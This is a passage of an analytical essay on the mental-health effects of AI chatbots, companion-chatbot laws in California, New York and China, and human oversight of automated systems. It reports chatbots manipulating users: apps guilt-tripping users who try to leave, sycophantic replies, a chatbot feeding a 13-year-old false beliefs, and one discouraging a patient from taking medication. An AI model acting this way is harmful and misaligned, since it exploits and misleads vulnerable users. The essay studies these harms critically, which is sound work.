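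Fang and colleagues' most widely repeated finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the researchers didn't assign how much time each person spent. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which can't account for someone who went through a breakup in the second week and then talked to ChatGPT every night. On average people used it for 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out the season as the reason.

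### Less time with people, and difficult goodbyes

A companion chatbot is available at any hour and requires nothing in return. People used to that may find friends tiring and spend less time with them. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern among users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 adults and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue. Those who used them more heavily at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

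The links are weak. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use were about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through displacement. The part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that doesn't pass through displacement is about 0.06, more than twice as large, although it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These estimates don't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that displacement mainly explains the link.

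They also measured time spent with people in the second survey only, together with chatbot use and well-being, so the figures would look much the same if unhappy people withdrew from company first and turned to chatbots afterwards. Of the original participants, 63 per cent had dropped out, many because they had left the website that recruited them. The researchers corrected statistically for some differences between those who stayed and those who dropped out, but they could not correct for differences they had not measured.

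Some companion apps also make it awkward to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user and say goodbye after a few exchanges. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each platform, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies hinted at something the user would miss, and others implied that leaving would hurt the character. Some pressed the user with questions or carried on as if he had not said goodbye. Such replies are likely when a persona is written to have feelings, since a hurt lover in a story wouldn't simply say good night. A company that measures success by how long people use its app has little reason to remove them.

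In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already infatuated also write more. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied the chatbot's messages.

### Children and teenagers

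Role-play can expose minors to sexual and dangerous content because the user and the chatbot write a story together, and the most likely continuation of a love scene is more of the scene. To stop the scene, the software has to detect that the user is a child, which is hard to judge from typing, and then break off a role it was designed to keep up. A service that only asks for a date of birth relies on users to answer honestly. Role-play also makes dangerous talk look like fiction. Moore and colleagues had to revise their classifier many times before it could distinguish role-play from what users really meant.

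Public concern has grown over cases such as the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who used ChatGPT. Both families sued. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of fever-like illness, total insomnia and bizarre behaviour. They found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Because she had physical symptoms, doctors also had to look for a bodily cause.

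The larger studies, by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, are of limited help here because they recruited only adults. A small average effect on adults doesn't rule out a larger one on a 13-year-old with less experience of being flattered. Companies could use their logs to find out how often minors receive sexual content more easily than anyone else could, provided they know which users are minors.

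### Help for people who have no other

Chatbots are cheap, available at all hours and don't lose patience, which makes them both useful and risky. The best evidence that one can treat illness comes from a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health care. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that more than 70 specialists spent a total of 100,000 hours working on it. The trial, described in *The Digital Mirror* and other reviews, involved 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list, and the benefit for weight concerns remained at eight weeks.

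A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing something. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* therefore asks for larger trials that compare chatbots with an active alternative. But for someone who can't get a therapist, the realistic alternative is no treatment, and Therabot did better than that. A more serious limit is that staff monitored Therabot's conversations. The trial therefore supports a specially built, monitored chatbot, but doesn't show that an unmonitored general-purpose one would do as well.

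Evidence on older therapy chatbots is encouraging but modest. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term falls in depression, with mixed results for anxiety. In the first of the randomised trials, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only written information, but the groups did not differ in anxiety. The difference in depression was about 0.44 standard deviations, which would make the average Woebot user less depressed than roughly two-thirds of the comparison group.

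Companionship also seems to help for a while. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, supported people emotionally or made them feel heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm chatbot improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than a cold one did, but this effect shrank over the month. If chatbots bring quick relief that fades, an afternoon's study and a year-long study could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

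Privacy is the best argument for leaving these conversations unsupervised. Kirk and colleagues' participants were notably comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the chatbot, even the coldest. Someone ashamed of a thought may confide it to a chatbot because no person will read it, but may keep it to themselves if a company employee might see it. Human monitoring could therefore save some users but stop others from confiding at all, and no trial described here measured how many would fall into each group. A practical compromise is to keep ordinary conversations private and involve people only when there are signs of danger, but this requires software that recognises danger reliably.

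### Whether chatbots cause the harm

Shah and Morrin use OpenAI's estimates to calculate that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, which implies that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimates. Based on that user count, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In October 2026, Bergson and colleagues were still relying on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for psychosis and mania.

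OpenAI warns that its estimates could change substantially because rare events are difficult to detect. If 150 of every 100,000 users were at risk, a detector that found 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The raw count would be more than seven times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges false positives in its post but gives no error rates for its detector.

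Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how much harm ChatGPT does. People in distress may seek out a chatbot, and any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. That would be about 1,500 deaths a week, and some of those people would have confided in ChatGPT shortly before. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 5 per cent, there would be about 75 more or fewer deaths a week, and nobody could detect either change by reading individual cases.

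Hospital records give more direct evidence of harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use, according to the notes, had worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

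Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 per cent is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded problem over more than three years. They say it is in line with OpenAI's figures, but those give the share of all users who show possible signs in one week. They also note that 24 of the 28 interactions were recorded after GPT-4o came out, but caution that their design can't show cause. More than half of the period they searched came after that release, and chatbots were gaining users throughout, so most of the cases would date from then even if GPT-4o were no worse than its predecessors.

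In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Futurism, 181 notes mentioned chatbots, and Moore and colleagues report that 38 patients had notes suggesting a chatbot had played a harmful role. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that these were mainly cases of worsened delusions, with some possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of the total, about five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish count includes every kind of harm. Both counts probably miss cases, since a note exists only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician thought it worth recording. They may also include cases in which the clinician wrongly blamed the chatbot.

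The order of events is often unclear even in a detailed case. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose symptoms had improved little after six weeks of medication. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. But when he was first referred, he was already withdrawn and believed he was receiving coded messages, so his retreat to the chatbot may have been a symptom of the illness as well as an obstacle to recovery. For reasons like these, *The Parallel Consultation* argues that case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

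The evidence is strongest for small effects on ordinary people. Randomised experiments show that chatbots can make people more attached to them and less willing to repair a quarrel. For psychosis and suicide, the evidence consists of transcripts in which a chatbot plainly gave dangerous replies, along with a plausible mechanism for harm. There is no estimate of how many people would have been well without the chatbot. The lack of an estimate is not evidence that chatbots are safe, and the transcripts do not show that chatbots harm more people than they help.

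### A measure to match crashes per mile

Chatbots have no agreed measure of harm equivalent to a robotaxi's injury crashes per mile. Researchers could count deaths, hospital admissions or bad replies, and divide by users, messages or hours, but each choice would give a different rate. OpenAI finds signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05 per cent of messages, but explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15 per cent of weekly users. The right comparison is also unclear, because a chatbot's user might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web or told no one.

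The most useful measure available soon would be the number of dangerous replies per thousand conversations in which a user discloses suicidal or delusional thoughts. It resembles the share of stopped school buses that self-driving vehicles pass, and it would allow comparisons between companies and between releases. Outside clinicians would have to judge a random sample of real conversations, including long ones, under strict privacy rules. The measure would still track the quality of replies rather than harm itself, so people would have to assume that better replies lead to less harm.

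To measure the harm itself, a company could introduce a new safeguard to a randomly chosen group of users first and let independent researchers compare that group with the rest. The trial would have to be very large to detect a change in rare outcomes. If 10 in 100,000 users a year had a psychiatric emergency with the safeguard and 15 in 100,000 had one without it, researchers would need about 785,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No university could run a trial of that size, but the two groups together would be only about 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Linking accounts to medical records would be harder, because it requires consent, and people in the early stages of a delusion may be the least likely to give it.

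Such a trial would compare one version of a chatbot with another, so it couldn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that could make that comparison, because it randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. The same design could show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people become heavy users if the trial had a few thousand participants, a year of follow-up and enough people who already talk to chatbots for hours.

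## Limits on what a chatbot may say, remember and pretend to be

The simplest limit on a chatbot is that it must not harm the person who uses it. Isaac Asimov gave this idea its best-known form in his robot stories of the 1940s. His First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In "Liar!" (1941) he applied the law to hurt feelings. A robot called Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing accident, so it knows which truths would cause pain. It falsely tells Susan Calvin, a psychologist, that the colleague she loves is in love with her, and an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. When Calvin finds out, she forces Herbie to consider that it will hurt people whether it answers them or stays silent, and the robot's mind collapses.

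The robot Herbie in Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" tries so faithfully to obey the First Law, which forbids harming humans, that it becomes sycophantic. A rule against physical injury seldom causes this problem, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian doesn't usually hurt her in some other way. But a chatbot asked about a failing marriage can hurt the user immediately with an honest answer or later with a soothing one, and refusing to answer may leave a desperate person alone. A company told only to avoid harm would have to decide which of these harms counts, and its users' ratings would favour the soothing answer. Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by regulating narrower things, such as whether a chatbot claims to be human, how long a child may use it and what it may remember.

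### Which chatbots the rules cover

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to companion chatbots. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), excludes customer-service bots, many work tools and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, covers the same chatbots but replaces SB 243's duties to minors with a much longer list, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

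New York also has two laws. Mondaq explains that one, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, for example by asking about feelings unprompted and remembering earlier conversations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the other on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It protects only minors but covers far more software. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes ChatGPT and homework helpers.

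China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). This narrower scope spares tutoring services but may miss many of the people at risk, who often confide in general-purpose chatbots. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* (2026) similarly notes that a writing assistant can become a confidant even if nobody designed it to be one.

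The table gives the main limits and the harm that each one targets. They protect all users unless the entry mentions minors.

| Limit | Harm it targets | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mistaking software for a person | Notice if the chatbot could pass for human | Notice at the start and every three hours | Notice, plus pop-ups for users who show signs of dependence |
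| Crisis protocol | Suicide and self-harm | Referral to a crisis service, with further steps for minors | Detection and referral to a crisis service | Intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Age assurance | Minors using a service meant for adults | Age signal from the device or app store, or child protections for everyone | A reasonable method; a user's claim to be an adult is not enough | Effective measures to identify minors |
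| Time limit | Very long sessions, less time with people | Minors: one hour at a stretch and two hours a day by default | None | Reminder every two hours; optional limits for minors |
| Memory limit | Attachment, and false beliefs that carry over | Minors: off by default | Minors: no personal information from earlier sessions or from over 12 hours ago | None, but users can delete their history |
| Banned personas | Attachment | Minors: no romantic interest or claims to be sentient | Minors: no claims to be human, have feelings or have a relationship with the user | Minors: no virtual partners or relatives |
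| Banned content | Dangerous acts, sexual exploitation | Suicide content; for minors, also sexual material and encouragement of drug use or disordered eating | Minors: similar list, plus encouragement of secrecy | Encouragement of self-harm, manipulation, and much political content |

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans protect adults as well as children, but they share some of the First Law's difficulty because an enforcer has to show actual or likely harm. If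 a companion app begs a user not to leave, a regulator would need to prove that the plea changed the user's decision and was likely to cause significant harm. New York's attorney general would only need to show that the app made an emotional appeal to a minor.

### Notices that nobody is there

Disclosure corrects the belief that a person is typing, but it does little about attachment, because people become attached to chatbots they know are software. A reminder every three hours would not have appeared in the short daily conversations that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It would reach people who talk late into the night, some of whom may be at the greatest risk. But one notice competes with everything else on the screen, including the chatbot's claims to be sentient.

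Adam's Law and New York's 2026 law therefore also restrict what the chatbot says about itself. California requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, that it can feel emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special relationship. If these measures work, the chatbot will at least not contradict the notice during the conversation.

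### When a user is in danger

Under SB 243, a company may not let its chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users in danger to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more people are in distress, the service grows or the detector raises more false alarms. It will also exclude conversations that the detector missed.

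Adam's Law also requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or harm herself to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach a helpline, or do both. The company should not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, which matters when the parent is the reason for her distress. A company that offers only the helpline option can comply without anyone learning of the danger unless the child uses it.

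The Chinese government's draft of December 2025 contained a stronger rule, which required an employee to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules contain no such duty, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* lists its removal among several changes that relaxed the draft. For adults as well as minors, Article 13 now requires companies to intervene, for example by providing help, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly. The article makes no exception for a dangerous guardian, according to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

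Cost alone would not have ruled out the draft's requirement. Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users and 0.15 per cent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. If an employee spent half an hour with each of those 150,000 people, the company would need about 1,900 full-time staff. False alarms could multiply that number several times, and the staff would need training in crisis work. Daum's objection is harder to answer with money, though a company could reduce the shock by first asking users whether they want to talk to a person.

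### Finding out who is a child

Most of these limits protect only minors, so they depend on *age assurance*, any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, from estimation to identity documents. SB 243's extra protections apply only when a company "knows" that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring a company either to determine each user's age, normally from an age bracket that the device's operating system or app store supplies, or to give everyone the protections meant for children. That bracket is only as accurate as the age somebody entered when setting up the device. If a father lent his daughter a tablet he had set up for himself, it would identify her as an adult.

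In New York, a company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require a government document or that lets the user remain anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

This law's universal age checks can work together with its definition of a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The age check prevents a company from staying ignorant on purpose, and the knowledge standard may protect a company that checked properly and was deceived. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) also says that such a company may have a defence. The Business Council, an employers' association, sees the two provisions as contradictory in its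 memo against an earlier version of the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

China can link an account to a phone number or national identity number, but Just Security notes that children get around this by registering with an adult's details.

### Limits on hours, memory and characters

Under Adam's Law, a child can use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. The daily limit allows 14 hours a week, 17 to 34 times as much as people talked to the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial. It therefore can't prevent the mild attachment they measured, but it can reduce the time lost to heavy use and interrupt the very long conversations in which safeguards tend to weaken. A child who reaches the limit can still switch to another company's chatbot.

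Adam's Law also turns off *persistent conversational memory*, the use of earlier conversations in later ones. A company may keep old conversations so that users aged 16 and over can continue them, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile. Given Kirk and colleagues' results, stopping delusions from carrying over is a better reason for turning off memory than reducing attachment.

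Forgetting can also be dangerous. If a girl writes on Monday that she has been saving up pills, the chatbot should be more careful when she asks about doses on Tuesday. Adam's Law allows for this by exempting information necessary for a child's safety. New York's memory clause has no such exemption. It forbids using information about a minor's health or well-being from any previous session, which, read literally, includes the girl's message about the pills. The clause needs a regulation, and the attorney general has the power to write regulations to carry out the law.

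The same trial gives more support to limits on personas. China bans companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and requires a parent's consent for children under 14 to use other human-like services. The draft rules also barred companies from imitating the relatives of elderly users, but the final version dropped this.

Enforcing persona limits suddenly can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In early July 2026 the companies behind Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, gave users ten days' notice that they would shut down the characters users had built. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users in March. Just Security describes people mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. The rules ban "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence.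 They did not require companies to remove adults' characters, but closing the feature was the safest way to comply. Fines reach only about $30,000 even when someone is hurt, so the power to suspend a service was probably the bigger threat. A longer notice period would have given users time to adjust and save their conversations.

Rules about goodbyes are easier to justify, because researchers have documented tactics that discourage users from leaving in real products, and a user who wants to leave loses nothing when the chatbot lets them. Chinese companies must end a session promptly when the user asks and may not try to prolong it. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. According to Just Security, laws taking effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027 restrict messages to minors that simulate abandonment.

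California's change of laws may leave a six-month gap in its protections for minors who use chatbots. National Law Review (2026) reports that Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its duties begin on 1 July. The act does not delay its deletion of SB 243's special duties to known minors. Between those dates, California appears to have no requirement for a break reminder every three hours and no chatbot rule specifically against sexual images for minors.

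### What companies have done themselves

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025, which goes further than California's law requires. OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, but with restrictions. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours and switch off memory. OpenAI's software also uses account information and behaviour to estimate whether a user is a minor. Just Security reports that users who are probably minors may get a version with safeguards against sexual role-play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. When a user is in acute distress, OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers may notify a linked parent or, in rare cases, the police.

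Age prediction spares most adults from showing a document, but it mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software recognises 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. It would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the restricted version and leave 10 minors in the adult one. A third of the restricted users would be adults, who would have to prove their age or accept the limits. A parent's settings also apply only to a particular account, so a teenager can escape them by opening a second one unless the software recognises him again.

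ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app. Reporters from Beijing Daily found that the app's minor mode left only four characters: three teachers and a homework helper. This limit is strict, but it applies only when the mode is on. Just Security read the app's privacy policy of 15 July and found that the company "may" require age verification but otherwise left the user or a guardian to turn on minor mode. A child who doesn't disclose his age could therefore keep the full range of characters. An outside test should measure how many minors end up in the restricted version as well as how safe that version is.

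### A tutor that praises an essay

New York's 2026 law shows how hard it is to define what a chatbot may say. Suppose a company runs an AI writing tutor and knows that one user is 15. She asks what the tutor thinks of her essay, and it replies, "I think your essay is strong." The law lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, and a feature qualifies if it produces the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, so that one sentence could be enough.

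| Clause | What it forbids | Does the sentence break it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Probably not, since thinking is not an emotion |
| (b) | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Possibly, since a tutor who judges work resembles a teacher |
| (c) | Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Probably, since "I think" introduces an opinion |
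| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | It depends on the essay |
| (e) | Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to her prompt | No |
| (f) | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | No, if the tutor uses only today's essay |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Possibly, if a trusting child would infer a mind |
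| (h) | Other features that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Not unless a regulation covers it |
| (i) | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | No |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults | No |
| (k) | Putting engagement ahead of the safety guardrails | No |
| (l) | Sexually explicit material | No |

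Clause (c) is the biggest problem. It covers opinions whether "prompted or unprompted", so it doesn't help the company that the girl asked for one. Clause (d) makes the sentence's legality depend on a judgment of the essay's quality, because the praise is flattery only if the essay is bad. The Indian Express (2026) notes that the law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Citizen Portal's account of the Assembly debate describes sycophancy as repeated, uncritical reinforcement, which would excuse a single compliment, but that wording is not in the law.

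The company could try to claim an exemption for chatbots that provide only "research or technical assistance" and can't respond on other topics. It's unclear whether essay feedback counts as technical assistance, and a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't qualify anyway.

It would be easier to change the reply. "The opening paragraph states the argument clearly, but the second example does not support it" avoids the opinion and the flattery, and is more useful to the student. But if she asks which of two endings the tutor prefers, it has to compare them without stating a preference, which is an odd requirement for a writing tutor. California's equivalent clause covers only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so it would allow the original sentence if the essay were decent. China's rules wouldn't apply to the tutor if it provided education without sustained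 emotional interaction.

### Vague words and free speech

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, said that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. In Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Chinese lawyers Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also want their own country's rules to define the key concepts and who has to comply more clearly.

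Defenders can reply that consumer law often uses broad words such as "deceptive", and that a precise list would be easy to evade. Regulations can also add detail later. But New York's law carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so vague terms could be expensive for developers. Because a language model's replies are partly random, no developer can guarantee that its model will never flatter anyone. If minors in New York received a million replies a day and one in 100,000 was flattering, there would be ten potential violations a day, with penalties of up to $250,000. Adam's Law handles this better because it requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed conduct, and a company can show that it took them. New York could adopt the same standard for flattery and opinions while keeping its outright bans on sexual material and help with suicide.

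The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content. A company could argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them. The state could reply that it is regulating the design of a product for children, and that requiring a factual notice is different from banning an idea. That argument is persuasive for rules on notices, time limits and encouragement of self-harm. It is weakest for clause (c), which would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that one novel is better than another, although nobody has shown that such an opinion is dangerous.

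China's rules show that a power to regulate chatbots' speech can extend to political content. Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation and encouragement of suicide, but also content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values". Limiting the rules to a narrow list of harms, each supported by evidence, is the best protection against such overreach. The American state laws may face federal opposition, since Mondaq (2026) reports that an executive order by President Trump authorises federal agencies to issue guidance on overriding state AI laws.

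### Privacy and the loss of useful help

A company has to check all its users to find the minors, and the Business Council objects that New York's law therefore subjects adults to age checks too. Someone who wants to confide a shameful thought might not do so after showing a driving licence, even if the company promises to delete the copy. New York's requirement for an alternative to official documents partly addresses this objection. California's device signal addresses more of it, because the chatbot company learns only an age bracket. The more private methods are also easier to fool. That is probably acceptable for limits on flattery or memory, where a missed child faces a modest risk, but less so for sexual role-play, where companies have reason to demand stronger proof.

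The Business Council also warns that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose the most if companies withdrew their products. Newsom faced a similar choice in 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill. According to the California Legislature, the bill would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful actions. Since almost any language model can produce a harmful reply, that standard could have amounted to a ban.

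Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7 per cent of those users found it helpful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also rate sycophantic advice highly. But mediocre advice may be better than none for a teenager with nobody else to ask.

Adam's Law is meant to preserve this help. It allows a chatbot to comfort a child or explain how to report abuse, but it targets chatbots that encourage a child to rely on them for emotional support. It also targets attempts to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is federally regulated as a medical device. A company that built something like Therabot for teenagers would therefore need to go through the federal process for medical devices, which is slow but would test whether the product works.

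### Adults have fewer protections

Many of the people in the worst documented cases are adults. The patient whom ChatGPT discouraged from taking his antipsychotic was in his thirties, and Adam's Law would not have helped him unless the company had chosen to treat all its users as children. New York's 2026 law also permits the "unsafe" features once a company has properly established that a user is an adult. The state's 2025 law would still have given him notices and crisis referrals, but a referral would have been little use to him because he believed his brain had been perfected.

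In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) attributes the difference to two views of the user. American law lets adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas the Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and tried to shape the chatbot's design. Just Security favours regulating emotional dependence for users of all ages, ideally through a federal law.

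Respect for adults' choices is a good reason not to impose children's time limits on them or take away their AI partners, as Doubao's shutdown showed. But it is a poor reason to let a chatbot make it hard for users to leave or talk them out of taking prescribed medicine, because few adults would choose either. A law could prohibit both for everyone without checking ages. China's exit rule already protects adults who want to leave without forbidding them an AI companion.

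## Whether a human supervisor can keep control

A company can enforce a chatbot time limit or a ban on romantic personas without anyone reading the conversations, but human oversight depends on a person who can understand, correct or stop the system. Whether that person makes driverless cars and chatbots safer depends on what the person can see and do, and how quickly, though many people who worry about these systems would feel safer if such a person were always there.

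### Four ways to supervise a machine

*Approval before each act* gives the supervisor the most power, because nothing happens until she agrees. It suits acts that are rare, important and not urgent, such as a coding agent's request to delete a database. It can't work for steering, which a car has to adjust many times a second. It is also impractical for chatbots. If a service sent a billion replies a day and each took 20 seconds to review, the company would need about 700,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

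In *live monitoring*, a person watches the system act and can intervene, as drivers do when supervising a Level 2 feature and test drivers do in prototype robotaxis. In *help on request*, nobody watches, and the software sends a question to a person when it can't resolve a situation. One person can then serve dozens of cars, but only with problems that the software detects. If it classifies a closed lane as open, it sends no request. *Review afterwards* means studying crash reports, logs or samples of conversations. It happens too late to prevent the initial harm, but reviewers can take their time and may prevent similar harm later.

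To keep control, any supervisor has to notice the danger, understand it, and have the time to respond and the means to change what happens. Most people who might supervise a self-driving car or a chatbot do not meet all four of these conditions.

| Supervisor | Notices the danger | Understands it | Has time | Has the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using a Level 2 feature | Only while watching | Usually | Often a few seconds | Wheel and brakes |
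| Robotaxi passenger | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Can ask the car to stop |
| Remote assistant | Only if the car sends a request | Only as well as the cameras allow | Yes, if the car is stationary | Advice |
| Chatbot user | Not if he believes the reply | Perhaps not in a crisis | Usually | Can close the application |
| Reviewer of flagged conversations | Only if software flags one | Only from the text | Often too late | Can alert someone or suspend the account |

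### Why people are bad at watching machines

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gives people the work they do worst. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but most of her reasoning applies to cars.

Bainbridge began with experiments on vigilance, which had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators write a log to keep them alert, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

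An operator who only watches also loses the fine timing that manual control requires, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time she takes over. She takes over when something has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual. She also knows too little about the situation. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to respond within seconds has no time to do this.

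A supervisor also can't check a computer's decisions as they are made if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than she can. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the task.

Where a process can fail within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For slower failures she recommended regular practice for operators, and she noted that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to intervene. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems she described remained.

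### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system failed. The federal investigators' account, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline:

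- Six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the phone she had placed in the centre console, which was streaming a television show.
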